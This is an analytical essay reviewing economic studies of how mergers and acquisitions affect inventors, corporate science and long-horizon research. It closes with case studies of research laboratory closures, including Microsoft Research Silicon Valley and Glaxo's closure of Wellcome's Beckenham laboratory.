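To estimate the lost output, Ornaghi and Cassi matched each inventor with two others whose companies nobody had bought. The matched inventors had filed their first patent in the same year and had the same number of patents over the previous five years, and their employers held similar numbers of patents. These are the average numbers of patents per person:

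| Inventors at acquired companies | Five years before | Five years after | Matched inventors, five years after | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exited | 4.12 | 0 | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Moved elsewhere | 3.39 | 1.51 | 3.72 | 2.21 |
| Stayed | 4.04 | 3.23 | 4.20 | 0.97 |

Ornaghi and Cassi describe the shortfall as about 30% for inventors who moved and 11% for those who stayed. These percentages are lower than one might expect from the table because Ornaghi and Cassi divide the shortfall by the matched inventors' patents from before and after the deal combined. For those who moved, that is 2.21 / (3.40 + 3.72). Compared with the matched inventors' patents after the deal alone, those who moved had 59% fewer and those who stayed had 23% fewer.

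Most of the shortfall came soon after the deal. In the fourth and fifth years, inventors who had moved filed 0.76 patents each, compared with 1.01 for their matches. Those who stayed had almost fully recovered, filing 1.10 compared with 1.15 for their matches. Long gaps between patents could explain part of this pattern, though, because an inventor who was in one at the time of the deal would file little just after it and more later.

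The choice of matches also affects the other two rows. Ornaghi and Cassi compared inventors who exited with inventors who kept patenting, but some of those who exited would have stopped anyway, so 3.07 overstates the loss caused by the acquisition. They compared inventors who moved with people who had not changed jobs. Anyone who changes jobs leaves unfinished work behind and has to settle into a new laboratory, so 2.21 includes the ordinary loss from moving as well as any harm from the acquisition.

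### Do other studies find the same?

*The impact of biotech acquisitions on inventor productivity* (Verginer and Riccaboni, 2025) followed 15,318 inventors through 1,375 acquisitions of biotechnology companies between 1990 and 2010. It compared them with inventors at companies that had not yet been acquired but later would be, a sensible choice because it excludes companies that never attract a buyer. The two groups followed similar trends before the deals and diverged afterwards, mostly within two years.

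Verginer and Riccaboni found a 13.5-point rise in the share of inventors who no longer filed patents for either the acquired company or its buyer. About 7 points of that rise came from inventors who moved and went on patenting, and the other 6.3 came from inventors who stopped patenting altogether. The 7 points are well below Ornaghi and Cassi's 12.2–18.9 for departures. Ornaghi and Cassi regard their result as close to the 13.5, but the two figures measure different things.

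Wang estimates a still smaller increase, of about 5 percentage points, in the rate at which inventors left acquired companies. The studies agree that acquisitions are associated with more departures, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and Ornaghi and Cassi's figures are at the high end.

For staff at start-ups, the differences are much larger. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher, used US census data to compare employees who joined through an acquisition with people the same kind of company had hired in the usual way. According to Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here's why*, 33% of the acquired workers left within a year, compared with 12% of ordinary hires with similar skills and experience. Kim's explanation, in *Organizational Mismatch* (2020), is that ordinary hires choose their employer, while most acquired employees have no say in the sale and may end up somewhere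 that doesn't suit them.

Ng and Stuart (2022), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, made the same kind of comparison with more than 30 million résumés and also found that acquired staff left at a much higher rate. The difference was larger for senior people and those with advanced degrees, and largest for people in critical roles, including technical ones. This fits the earlier finding that large technology companies had kept only 45% of a start-up's employees after three years. But these studies cover all kinds of staff, and they don't measure how many people would have left if nobody had bought the start-up.

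He and Xue found that departures can also fall after a merger, using data on about 3,300 US mergers from 2005 to 2017 and 21,500 inventors at the acquired companies. If only three companies employ specialists in some technology and two of them merge, a specialist who is unhappy at the merged company has one other place to go instead of two. He and Xue identified inventors in roughly this position, whose field was already concentrated in a few companies and became noticeably more concentrated through the merger.

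Five years after the merger, inventors with few alternatives were about 5% less likely to have left than similar inventors whose companies had not merged, while other inventors at acquired companies were about 5% more likely to have left. But the inventors with few alternatives filed about 20% fewer patents a year than the other acquired inventors, and their earnings fell by 10%, compared with 4% for the others. A successful patent normally raised an inventor's pay by about 3%, but after these mergers it raised their pay by almost nothing. When companies announced a merger but did not complete it, He and Xue found no such differences.

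Scientists may stay at an acquired laboratory because they have nowhere else to go, so a low departure rate doesn't prove that the laboratory is doing well.

| Study | Who | Compared with | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornaghi and Cassi | Drug company inventors | Inventors at companies nobody bought | Moved: up 12.2–18.9 points. Exited: up 7.6–17.5 points |
| Verginer and Riccaboni | Biotechnology inventors | Inventors at companies bought later | Moved or exited: up 13.5 points |
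| Wang | Inventors in many industries | Inventors at similar companies that did not merge | Up about 5 points |
| He and Xue | US inventors in many industries | Similar inventors whose companies did not merge | Down about 5% where few other employers remained, up about 5% elsewhere |
| Kim | Start-up staff | Ordinary new hires | 33% in the first year, against 12% |
| Ng and Stuart | Start-up staff | Ordinary hires at the same buyer | Much higher, above all for senior staff |

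### Who loses more, those who move or those who stay?

The studies conflict on whether output falls more among scientists who leave or those who stay. Ornaghi and Cassi found that inventors who moved lost more than twice as many patents each as those who stayed. Verginer and Riccaboni found that output fell further among those who stayed, and Wang found that people who left became more productive.

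Verginer and Riccaboni also say that inventors who leave are more productive than those who stay, but their estimates don't support this. The leavers' output fell by less, but they still filed fewer patents than the stayers after the deal. The group of leavers also includes people who had left before the acquisition and people who gave up patenting. If someone's output had already collapsed two years before the deal, it could not fall much further, and this could explain much of the smaller fall.

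Wang's finding that leavers' output rose by about 4% is probably weak evidence about acquired scientists, because it seems to combine everyone who left either company. The buyers in the sample had 17 times as many inventors as the companies they bought, so most of the leavers were probably the buyers' own staff. Ornaghi and Cassi report that in the 2024 version of the study, Wang found a decline in patents among the acquired inventors. Other companies may still gain from the departures. In a 2023 dissertation, Wang found that companies that hired inventors after a merger then patented more. Wang used differences in how strictly courts in different US states enforce non-compete agreements to argue that the new hires caused the increase.

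Ornaghi and Cassi therefore have the best evidence that people who move lose more output than people who stay, at least in the first few years, though any job change would cause some of that loss. As a group, the people who stay may lose just as much because there are more of them. In Ornaghi and Cassi's sample, the 2,675 moves account for about 5,900 missing patents (2.21 each), and the 6,946 cases of staying account for about 6,700 (0.97 each). He and Xue likewise attribute most of the decline to people who stayed. Persuading everyone to stay would therefore solve only part of the buyer's problem.

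### What protects scientists

Acquisitions disrupt experienced inventors less. Verginer and Riccaboni's estimates imply that the chance of leaving rises by about 17 percentage points for an inventor who filed a first patent two years before the deal, but by only 7 points for one who first filed twenty years before. If they stay, the newer inventor's output falls by nearly 20% and the more experienced one's by about 6%. Verginer and Riccaboni suggest that inventors with long records get money and equipment from their new managers more easily because the buyer can judge them better.

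The same study's figures show little sign that working on the same technologies as the buyer protected inventors from the acquisition, though the study concludes that such inventors are also safer. Inventors who shared at least four patent classes with the buyer filed the most patents after the deal, but they had also filed the most before it. The output of those who stayed fell by about 16%, compared with 9% for those who stayed and had no classes in common with the buyer. The chance of leaving rose by about 12 percentage points in both groups.

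How the buyer runs the laboratory afterwards may matter more. Paruchuri, Nerkar and Hambrick (2006), in *Acquisition Integration and Productivity Losses in the Technical Core*, studied 3,933 inventors at acquired drug companies. They found that inventors generally became less productive when the buyer integrated the company, meaning that it merged the company's staff, sites, management and projects into its own. The drop was largest for those who had lost the most status and centrality, which is roughly how much other people's work depended on them. For example, the leading chemist in a company of forty might decide which ideas get tried and advise colleagues, but might need approval from a committee that doesn't know them once the company is merged into one of four thousand.

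This suggests that a buyer who wants the research to continue should leave the laboratory alone. *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) supports this by listing lost autonomy among the reasons start-up staff leave, along with the departure of founders and forced integration or relocation. Many of those who leave start new companies, some of which compete with the buyer. *The Impact of Acquisitions in the Biotechnology Sector on R&D Productivity* (Verginer, Parisi and colleagues, 2023) describes an older survey of 89 companies (Ranft and Lord, 2000), in which an average of 22.7% of R&D staff left after a deal. The companies considered R&D staff the most important group to keep.

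The case for autonomy is plausible but not proven. Buyers may leave successful laboratories alone and integrate the struggling ones, in which case the independent laboratories would do better even if independence made no difference. Autonomy also has a drawback. The stated reason for a deal is often to combine the knowledge of the two companies' scientists, which can't happen if they never work together.

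Ornaghi and Cassi's results seem at first to favour integration. Of the inventors who stayed, 57% went on to work with the buyer's scientists. Over the five years after the deal, these collaborators filed 4.43 patents each and their matches filed 4.54, a difference that could easily be chance. The inventors who stayed but did not collaborate filed 1.66 each, while their matches filed 3.73. This second group accounted for almost all of the loss among those who stayed.

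The collaborators differed from the other scientists before the deal, so their better outcomes may not mean that collaboration protects scientists. They had filed 4.62 patents each in the previous five years, compared with 3.26 for the others. Ornaghi and Cassi allow for this by comparing each group with inventors who had equally good records, but they warn that the choice of collaborators was not random. Managers know things that aren't in the patent record, such as which project has just had a promising result. If they put the people on that project into joint teams and leave the people on a failing project where they are, the first group will do better whether or not working together helps. In *Relationship-Specific Investments and Firms' Boundaries*, Bena, Erel and colleagues (2023) found that inventors whose skills complemented the other company's patents were more likely to stay, which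 is a reason to expect this kind of sorting.

There may also be a purely statistical reason. We only know that someone collaborated if they have a joint patent. Suppose that every patent has a 30% chance of including one of the buyer's scientists, and that collaboration has no effect on productivity. An inventor who files one patent after the deal then has a 30% chance of counting as a collaborator, while one who files four has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). If a single joint patent is enough to count, productive inventors are more likely to end up in the collaborating group because they file more patents.

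*Inter-Firm Inventor Collaboration and Path-Breaking Innovation*, a study of US mergers and inventors' careers from 1976 to 2019, finds that joint teams produce more path-breaking patents than teams from either company alone. Combining what the two groups know may explain this, but managers could also have given the joint teams the best ideas. A buyer that made every acquired scientist join a mixed team therefore could not count on the results that the chosen collaborators achieved, and might well get the losses that Paruchuri and colleagues found.

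## Is long-horizon research cut first?

A company can shift money from research to development without changing its total R&D spending, so economists need to measure the two separately to learn whether new owners cut long-horizon research first.

*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015) treats scientific papers by a company's employees as a sign of research and patents as a sign of development. A company that moves from research to development should therefore publish less but patent as much as before. The final version, *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (2018), covers 4,608 listed US companies, whose employees wrote about 452,000 papers in science and engineering journals between 1980 and 2006.

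The number of papers a company publishes is an imperfect measure of its long-horizon research. Drug companies, for example, also publish clinical studies to persuade doctors that their drugs work. But a company that stops doing research with no foreseeable product will usually publish less.

Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s went from about 19 papers a year to about 14 over a decade. Papers in the most influential quarter of journals fell by roughly 30% a decade, while those in the least influential quarter hardly fell. IBM's papers fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626. Drug companies, which most merger studies cover, published more papers over the period, but fewer in the top journals.

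Companies were therefore doing less science whether or not they merged. To learn what effect mergers had, Arora and colleagues looked at how much buyers paid for a target's papers and what its scientists published after the merger.

### What buyers paid for

Arora and colleagues examined 26,884 acquisitions between 1985 and 2007. They estimated the percentage by which a company's price rises when its number of papers rises by 1% (the elasticity), adjusting for the company's size, industry, country and patents. They gave more weight to recent and well-cited papers, and added one to every company's total so that they could include companies with no papers.

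For deals up to 1997, the elasticity was 0.17. Among targets that had published anything, the average weighted total was 3, so a company with that total sold for about 27% more than a similar one with no papers, because (1 + 3)^0.17 = 1.27. For deals from 1998 onwards, the elasticity was −0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so buyers no longer paid extra for a company that published.

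Acquirers kept paying for patents. The elasticity of a target's sale price to its patents was 0.07 both before and after 1997, so a target with 31 patents, the average, sold for about 27% more than one with none. The result for papers holds even without the deals from 1999 to 2001, during the technology bubble. But it comes from few companies, because only 836 of the targets had published a paper.

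If buyers won't pay for science, founders have to turn it into patents or products before they sell, which takes longer and costs more. Arora and colleagues warn that some may never start.

Investors seem to have lost interest in corporate science at about the same time as managers did. At companies with established research, each additional paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s, but only about $295,000 a decade later.

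### What the acquired scientists published

Arora and colleagues then compared each target's papers in the three years before the deal with those in the three years after it. They did the same for patents:

| Deals | Average papers a year | Change after the deal | Average patents a year | Change after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1996 | 0.57 | +0.01 (not significant) | 6.6 | +2.0 |
| 1997–2004 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 10.3 | +0.2 (not significant) |

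After the later deals, papers fell by about a third of the average while patents didn't fall. This is the most direct evidence that buyers reduce research before development. But the average target published only about one paper every two years, and after a later deal it published one fewer every five years. The result is therefore better evidence about companies that do a little science than about large research laboratories.

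The published article keeps both merger results, with the same figures. Its table labels them as logarithms, which would make the fall in papers about 18% rather than a third. The label is probably a mistake, because the working paper gives the same figures for plain numbers of papers and the article's text still gives the fall as a third.

A more serious problem is that Arora and colleagues compared each target only with its own past, not with similar companies that weren't acquired. The number of papers was falling at other companies too, by about 20% a decade at the average company that published. The years compared before and after a deal are four years apart on average, so that trend alone would have reduced a target's papers by about 8%. This is perhaps a quarter of the fall at targets, or more if the trend was steeper among small companies or in later years.

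The timing of the sale could explain some of the remaining fall in publications. Start-ups often publish while testing whether an idea is sound, then stop publishing and develop a product. If buyers tend to arrive between those two stages, the number of papers will fall after the deal regardless of who owns the company. Comparing the acquired start-ups with a matched group of unacquired ones of the same age would have shown how much of the fall this explains.

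The earlier deals are a partial check on whether start-ups naturally publish less after the stage at which they are sold. If they did, the number of papers would have fallen after those deals too, and it did not. The change in the late 1990s could have been in the kind of company buyers chose, rather than in how they treated its scientists.

Departures may also contribute to the fall in papers. Arora and colleagues counted papers that carried the target's name, plus the buyer's papers that had an author who had previously published at the target. A scientist who left for a university and kept publishing would disappear from the count, and Ornaghi and Cassi found that such moves are more common around acquisitions. However, Arora and colleagues counted patents in the same way, and patents didn't fall, so departures could explain the difference only if the people who published were more likely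 to leave than the people who patented.

### Less science, or more secrecy?

In the working paper, Arora and colleagues sorted companies' papers by how basic the journal was. Papers in the most basic journals declined, but papers in the most applied ones did not. This suggests that the fall in papers wasn't only due to greater secrecy, because, they argue, a secretive company would first hold back its applied papers, which are the most useful to competitors.

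The test is less decisive than it sounds, because only about 40% of the papers could be sorted and the difference between the two trends could be due to chance. Among companies that published, the share of papers in basic journals fell by a statistically significant amount, which is better evidence.

The published article replaces the comparison of basic and applied journals with a comparison of influential and minor ones. This is weaker evidence against secrecy, because an influential journal isn't necessarily a basic one. Arora and colleagues also concede that an applied paper may reveal little if the company has already patented its contents. In that case, a secretive company would have no particular reason to hold back applied papers first.

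They also cite the prices as evidence that buyers came to value the science itself less. Buyers had paid extra for start-ups that published papers, and that premium disappeared, whereas a buyer that wanted the science but not the publicity would still have paid for good scientists. But this assumes that papers remained an equally good sign of scientific ability. If the start-ups with the best science had become the most secretive, the link between papers and price would have weakened even if buyers valued science as much as before.

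Spending figures don't depend on what companies publish, so they avoid this problem. According to US government surveys, basic and applied research fell from 28% of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009. (The NCSES figures for 2023 also add up to 21%, so the shift may have stopped.) So secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline in papers across US companies.

A buyer with stricter rules about publishing could cause the same fall in papers without cancelling any research. This is harder to rule out for acquired companies, because Arora and colleagues did not compare basic and applied journals before and after a deal. It is also unclear whether the best work suffered most. In the working paper, the number of papers weighted by citations fell by 27% after the later deals, slightly less than the unweighted number did. The published article reports that the weighted fall was larger, but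 gives no figure.

### More patents, less original inventions

Patents can also show a change in the kind of research a company does. Valentini (2012), in *Measuring the effect of M&A on patenting quantity and quality*, compared merged US makers of medical devices and photographic equipment with matched companies from 1988 to 1996. The merged companies gained patents but lost quality on three measures:

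- *Impact* is a patent's influence on later inventions.
- *Originality* is how wide a range of technologies the invention draws on.
- *Generality* is how wide a range of technologies can use it.

Economists usually calculate a patent's originality from the earlier patents it cites. They take the share of citations that go to each field of technology, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from one. A patent whose four citations all go to one field scores 1 − 1² = 0. If the citations go to four different fields, it scores 1 − 4 × (¼)² = 0.75. Economists calculate generality with the same formula, using the later patents that cite the invention.

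The lower scores suggest that merged companies moved towards smaller improvements in familiar fields. But the scores are averages, which also fall when a company starts patenting minor ideas it would previously have ignored. Suppose a company has ten patents with five citations each and adds five more with one citation each. Its average falls from 5 to 3.7, although it has lost none of its good inventions. The number of patents did rise, so this could explain some of the decline in quality.

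An earlier version of the study, *Mergers & Acquisitions and technological performance* (2005), found that the number of patents either rose or did not change significantly, while their quality fell. The fall in quality is therefore the firmer result, though it may depend on which companies merge. *M&A and the Profile of Inventive Activity* (2012), which Valentini co-wrote, found better results in the same industry when the two companies differed in the resources they used to make and sell products. Differences in technology helped only when the companies served closely related markets.

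Evidence from other industries is mixed. Well-cited patents fell about as much as other patents after the large drug mergers that Ornaghi studied, while citations per patent rose after the hard disk mergers.

### Why slow research is hard to fund without a merger

The science that US companies gave up was still useful. Arora and colleagues found that companies' patents cited scientific papers at least as often as before, and that the cited papers were about ten years old on average throughout the period. Companies could increasingly get the science they needed from others, by reading university papers or buying licences or start-ups.

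The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that a company with many different products has more reason to do basic research, because it is more likely to have a use for whatever it discovers. If so, a merger between companies in different fields should encourage basic research, and one followed by the sale of whole divisions should discourage it. The working paper found that companies published less as their range of business narrowed, but the published article doesn't include this test.

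Slow research also gets less patent protection, as *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) explains for drugs. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies have to file before they begin trials in patients. If the trials take 15 years, the company has only five years left to sell the drug without competition, but society can use the drug until something better replaces it.

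In a simplified version of their model, a year's use of the drug is worth d times as much as a year's use one year earlier, because people prefer benefits sooner and the drug may become obsolete. If the drug takes t years to reach the market, its total useful life, in years at today's value, is

dᵗ / (1 − d).

The company earns money only until the patent expires, so its protected life is

(dᵗ − d²⁰) / (1 − d).

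The table compares a fast drug with a slow one. It sets d at 0.95 for society and for a patient company, and at 0.90 for an impatient company, which cares less about later profits. The numbers are invented, and both drugs are certain to work.

| | Ready after 3 years | Ready after 15 years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful life, for society | 17.1 | 9.3 | 46% |
| Protected life, patient company | 10.0 | 2.1 | 79% |
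| Protected life, impatient company | 6.1 | 0.8 | 86% |

Delay lowers the drug's value to companies much more than its value to everyone else. Even a perfectly patient company therefore does too little slow research, and an impatient one does even less.

In the table, if an impatient company buys a patient one, the value of the fast drug's protected life falls by 39%, from 10.0 to 6.1 years of profit, and that of the slow drug by 60%, from 2.1 to 0.8. Suppose finishing either drug costs 1.5 years of profit. The old owner would have finished both, but the new owner would finish only the fast one. A buyer that borrowed heavily for the takeover might do the same, because higher borrowing costs make later profits worth less. But if a start-up's investors wanted their money back quickly, a more patient buyer could finish a slow drug that they would have dropped.

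Budish and colleagues tested whether delay discourages companies by studying clinical trials of cancer treatments from 1973 to 2011. A trial usually has to show that patients live longer, so it takes more time when patients would have survived for years anyway. In their example, a private company paid for a three-year trial for patients with advanced prostate cancer, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial for patients with early disease.

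The same pattern appears across all cancers. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread to other parts of the body, where about 10% of patients survive five years. Only about 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, where about 70% do, and just over 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Adjusting for the years of life lost to each stage of cancer made little difference.

Budish and colleagues tested whether early cancers have fewer trials because they offer fewer scientific opportunities. They looked at cancers for which regulators accept earlier signs that a drug works, so that a trial doesn't have to wait for deaths. Among these cancers, those with longer survival did not have fewer trials, which suggests that delay itself discourages research. *What inventions are we missing?* (Williams, 2019) presents this as a comparison between blood cancers and other cancers.

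Public funders also ran fewer trials where patients survived longer, as one would expect, since society benefits from quick results too. But the number of privately funded trials fell more steeply as survival time rose. US regulators had approved six drugs for preventing cancer, each on the basis of either early signs or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the delays.

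"Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?" (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) doesn't determine how much of the underinvestment comes from patents and how much from companies' impatience. Williams told Medical Xpress (2015) that, given their incentives, the companies weren't necessarily "doing anything wrong". Some research would be unprofitable even with an unlimited patent. For example, no company would pay for a large trial testing whether a certain kind of exercise prevents heart disease, because it couldn't charge people for exercising.

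### Does it matter who the new owner is?

Private equity buyouts help separate the effects of a change of owner from those of combining two companies. In a typical buyout, an investment fund buys a company or division, largely with borrowed money, and plans to sell it a few years later. The fund usually has no laboratory of its own to combine with the target's. If impatient owners and debt are what damage long-horizon research, buyouts should damage it as much as mergers do.

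*Private Equity and Long-Run Investment* (Lerner, Sorensen and Stromberg, 2010) examined 472 buyouts between 1986 and 2005, comparing patents from up to three years before each deal with patents from up to five years after it. The companies filed about as many patents as before, and other inventors cited the new ones more often. The patents' originality and generality did not fall. Patents became more concentrated in fields where the company was already strong, and their quality improved most in those fields.

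Inventions got worse after the mergers that Valentini studied but not after buyouts, judged by the same kinds of score. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different industries and years, but it suggests that combining two companies harms research more than a change of owner does.

Lerner and colleagues acknowledge that the funds may have chosen companies whose research was about to improve, though they think this played a small part. Many of the companies were in older industries where patents matter less. The original data covered about 11,000 buyouts, but the study includes only companies with at least one patent around the time of the deal. It follows patents for only five years, so it provides little evidence about research that would have paid off after ten.

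The type of buyout may matter too. The most common type in the sample was the purchase of a division from a larger company, and a division its parent had neglected could well do better on its own. *The Effect of U.S. Public-to-Private Leveraged Buyouts on Innovation* argues that buyouts of whole listed companies probably reduce innovation, because interest payments use up money that could have funded research and patents.

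The earlier studies that Lerner and colleagues summarize only partly support this argument. Companies with more debt do spend less on R&D, but this may be because struggling companies have both more debt and less research. Hao and Jaffe (1993), who tried to separate the two explanations, found that debt clearly reduced research only at the smallest companies. Lichtenberg and Siegel (1990) found that 43 companies increased their research spending after buyouts in the 1980s, even relative to similar companies. Hall (1990) looked at 76 buyouts of listed companies and concluded that they had little effect on innovation overall, partly because such companies did little research to begin with.

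A stock market listing also changes a company's owners, exposing its managers to investors who may care mainly about the next few quarters. Budish and colleagues report that Bernstein (2015) found lower-quality research at listed companies than at privately held ones. This fits the idea that owners with short horizons discourage ambitious research, but Bernstein did not directly measure how long projects took to pay off.

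However, stock market pressure is unlikely to be the main reason companies gave up science. When Arora and colleagues repeated their analysis with European companies from 1997 to 2007, the number of papers fell at about the same rate at unlisted and listed companies.

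## Why do companies close research laboratories?

Some famous laboratories closed after a takeover, while others closed, or lost most of their long-horizon research, under the company that founded them. People often cite both kinds as evidence that mergers destroy research, so we need to know what led to a closure before counting it as evidence about mergers.

### Microsoft Research Silicon Valley

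Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Silicon Valley in August 2001. It worked mainly on distributed computing, in which many computers work together as one reliable system, as well as on privacy, security and related theory. Two of its researchers, Charles Thacker and Leslie Lamport, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

*The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs* (Singer and Malkhi, 2017) describes the closure of Microsoft Research's Silicon Valley laboratory, where Dahlia Malkhi had worked. On 18 September 2014, the researchers woke to an email, sent at 7 am, calling them to a meeting with the vice president of research. At 10 am most of them received their notice. The laboratory closed the next day, according to the Computing Research Association's article *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR’s Letter to the Academic Community*.

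GeekWire reported that Microsoft was cutting about 50 research jobs at its Silicon Valley laboratory and moving some operations to its laboratories in Redmond, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Microsoft's *Roy Levin*, a page about the laboratory's director, says it had about 65 researchers, while Bailis (2014), in *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved*, gives 75. These figures may be higher than the number of job cuts partly because some people kept their jobs. MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Responds To Academic Research Community With An Open Letter* says that Microsoft offered some of the researchers posts at its other laboratories, and a commenter on a computer science blog wrote that Lamport was among the few it retained.

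### How much of this came from the Nokia purchase?

Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in April 2014 and announced the largest layoffs in its history three months later. In *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture*, an email to staff, the new chief executive, Nadella (2014), said that Microsoft would cut up to 18,000 jobs, and that about 12,500 of them (69%) came from combining the phone business with Microsoft. His reason for the other cuts was to simplify how the company worked, with fewer layers of management, so the acquisition may not explain the closure.

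The 12,500 jobs may not all have been held by people from Nokia. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft will cut 18,000 jobs by June 2015* noted that it was unclear how many of these cuts would fall on each side. But a laboratory for distributed computing had little to do with making phones, so its 50 jobs were almost certainly among the other 5,500.

The same article says that about 25,000 people had joined from Nokia, bringing Microsoft's workforce to about 127,000. Without them Microsoft had about 102,000 employees, and 5,500 cuts would be 5.4% of that. Microsoft Research had just over 1,000 people, so losing 50 reduced its staff by a little under 5%, assuming it made no other cuts. It therefore seems to have lost about the same share of its staff as the rest of the original company.

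This fits the account of Harry Shum, the executive in charge of research, who later wrote that every organisation within Microsoft, including his own, had to take part in the job cuts. The purchase of Nokia may still have contributed indirectly, because a company already cutting 12,500 jobs may find it easier to cut others. But nobody had acquired the laboratory, and the stated reasons for closing it didn't involve Nokia.

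Microsoft could also have afforded to keep the laboratory. In the same week, the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion for the maker of the video game Minecraft. If each of the 50 researchers cost $400,000 a year (an invented figure), that sum would have funded them all for 125 years.

### The open letter and the reply

In October, 28 computer scientists, most of them professors, sent an open letter to Shum and two other research executives. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* summarises their complaints. They objected that the closure was sudden and badly timed, since universities hire on a yearly cycle and some researchers might have no post until September 2015. They asked Microsoft to help pay for temporary university posts and to explain its plans for research. They also wrote that they could no longer recommend Microsoft as highly to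 their students.

Matt Welsh, a Google engineer and former Harvard professor, thought the letter was absurd. In *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*, Welsh (2014) argued that nearby companies were already recruiting the researchers, that Google also did a lot of research, and that losing about 75 people would do little harm to a division of more than 1,000. One reader replied that the researchers could find jobs in industry but would have to give up research agendas they had followed for years.

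Welsh was right that few of the researchers would be unemployed for long, but this reader was concerned with whether anyone would pay them to continue the same work. A scientist who moves to a product team may look like a success in patent or employment records even though the original research has stopped.

The complaint about timing is weaker than it looks. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014) pointed out that September is a good month to lose a research job, because applications for the next academic year are due a few months later. Someone dismissed in March would have missed them. In effect, the professors were asking for the researchers to be paid for longer. Another commenter made a better case for advance notice. Most employees can guess from their team's revenue whether their jobs are at risk, but researchers whose work has no direct connection to sales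 cannot.

Shum replied a week after the letter, saying that Microsoft remained committed to fundamental research and still had more than 1,000 people doing research. He promised to help those affected but gave no details. He also did not explain why Microsoft had closed this laboratory instead of making smaller cuts at all twelve. Closing one site saves the cost of running it and keeps the other groups intact. But Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, thought that dismissing many top performers along with everyone else would make researchers at the remaining laboratories feel vulnerable too.

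### What became of the work

The laboratory's best-known result is differential privacy, a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one person. It works by adding carefully chosen random errors. A method is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible results,

P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it).

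If ε is 0.1, including one person's data can't make any result more than about 11% likelier, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person is in the database.

The research took years to become useful. In a comment on Reingold's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab*, a former intern recalls working with Cynthia Dwork in the summer of 2002 on what confidentiality in a database should mean. The existing definitions failed, and so did their first attempts. The founding paper appeared in 2006. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, credits it to Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. Dwork and McSherry worked at the laboratory.

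Singer and Malkhi say that Microsoft did not use differential privacy, but that Apple and Google adopted it about a decade later. The US Census Bureau applied it to census data in 2020. Dwork has since told the journalist Angwin that every Apple device and the Chrome browser use it, and that Microsoft uses it for the data Windows sends back about its own operation. The introduction to Dwork (2026) says that a recent US government action would ban differential privacy and nearly all other modern methods of protecting the data behind official statistics, for example in the 2030 census.

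If Microsoft had judged the laboratory's work on differential privacy in 2014 by how much money it had earned the company, the work would have looked like a failure. Most of the benefit came later and went to others. Closing the laboratory did not prevent others from benefiting, because the central ideas had already been public for eight years.

The work on distributed systems moved mainly with the people who did it. According to Bailis, almost every later system of its kind uses ideas from Dryad, which spread large computations over many machines. A newer project, Naiad, could update its answers as data arrived instead of starting again. When the laboratory closed, the team had been working on Naiad since 2011. Five of its six main authors went to Google. *TensorFlow* (Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced Google's widely used machine learning software, came out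 14 months after the closure, and six of its 40 authors had worked at the Microsoft laboratory. The sixth Naiad author, McSherry, co-founded Materialize, a company whose technology is based on the Naiad paper, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Materialize* (2020).

After the laboratory closed, Microsoft went on using storage codes that the laboratory's researchers had helped develop. These let a data centre rebuild lost data from a small number of surviving pieces. A visitor to the laboratory commented on Reingold's post, without giving a source, that the codes had saved the company half a billion dollars. Even a small part of that sum would have paid for the laboratory for years.

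It is harder to tell what the researchers would have done if they had stayed together. Another former intern recalls working on a problem with one researcher for about a month. They had made some progress but were stuck in places until they had lunch with a colleague, Li Zhang, who knew which mathematical tools they needed. Singer and Malkhi call this "critical mass" and say Microsoft lost it for good. These tributes come from friends and former colleagues, so they probably make the laboratory sound better than it was. Still, they describe a loss that a count of how many people found new jobs would miss.

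Some groups re-form. Singer and Malkhi trace Microsoft's laboratory back to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where Robert Taylor ran the computer science group. Taylor left in 1984 to start a laboratory for the computer maker Digital, and about a dozen colleagues followed. Levin later directed that laboratory, then left in 2001, after Compaq had bought Digital, to co-found Microsoft's. After 2014, some of the Microsoft group started again at the software company VMware. At each step, another company was willing to pay for the same kind of research.

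### Closures after a takeover

Glaxo's closure of Wellcome's laboratory in Beckenham, south of London, is a much clearer example of what a merger can do. Glaxo bought Wellcome in 1995 and announced the closure within months. Two winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine, John Vane and James Black, had worked at Beckenham, but Glaxo was opening its own large research centre at Stevenage, north of London, and did not need both sites. Wellcome's research director, Salvador Moncada, went to University College London with some colleagues and founded a research institute there.

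Pfizer closed several laboratories it had acquired. In 2003 it bought Pharmacia, which owned the former Searle laboratory in Skokie, Illinois, where scientists had worked on the painkiller Celebrex. Pfizer announced that year that it would close the site. As at Beckenham, the closure followed so soon after the takeover that the takeover was almost certainly the cause.

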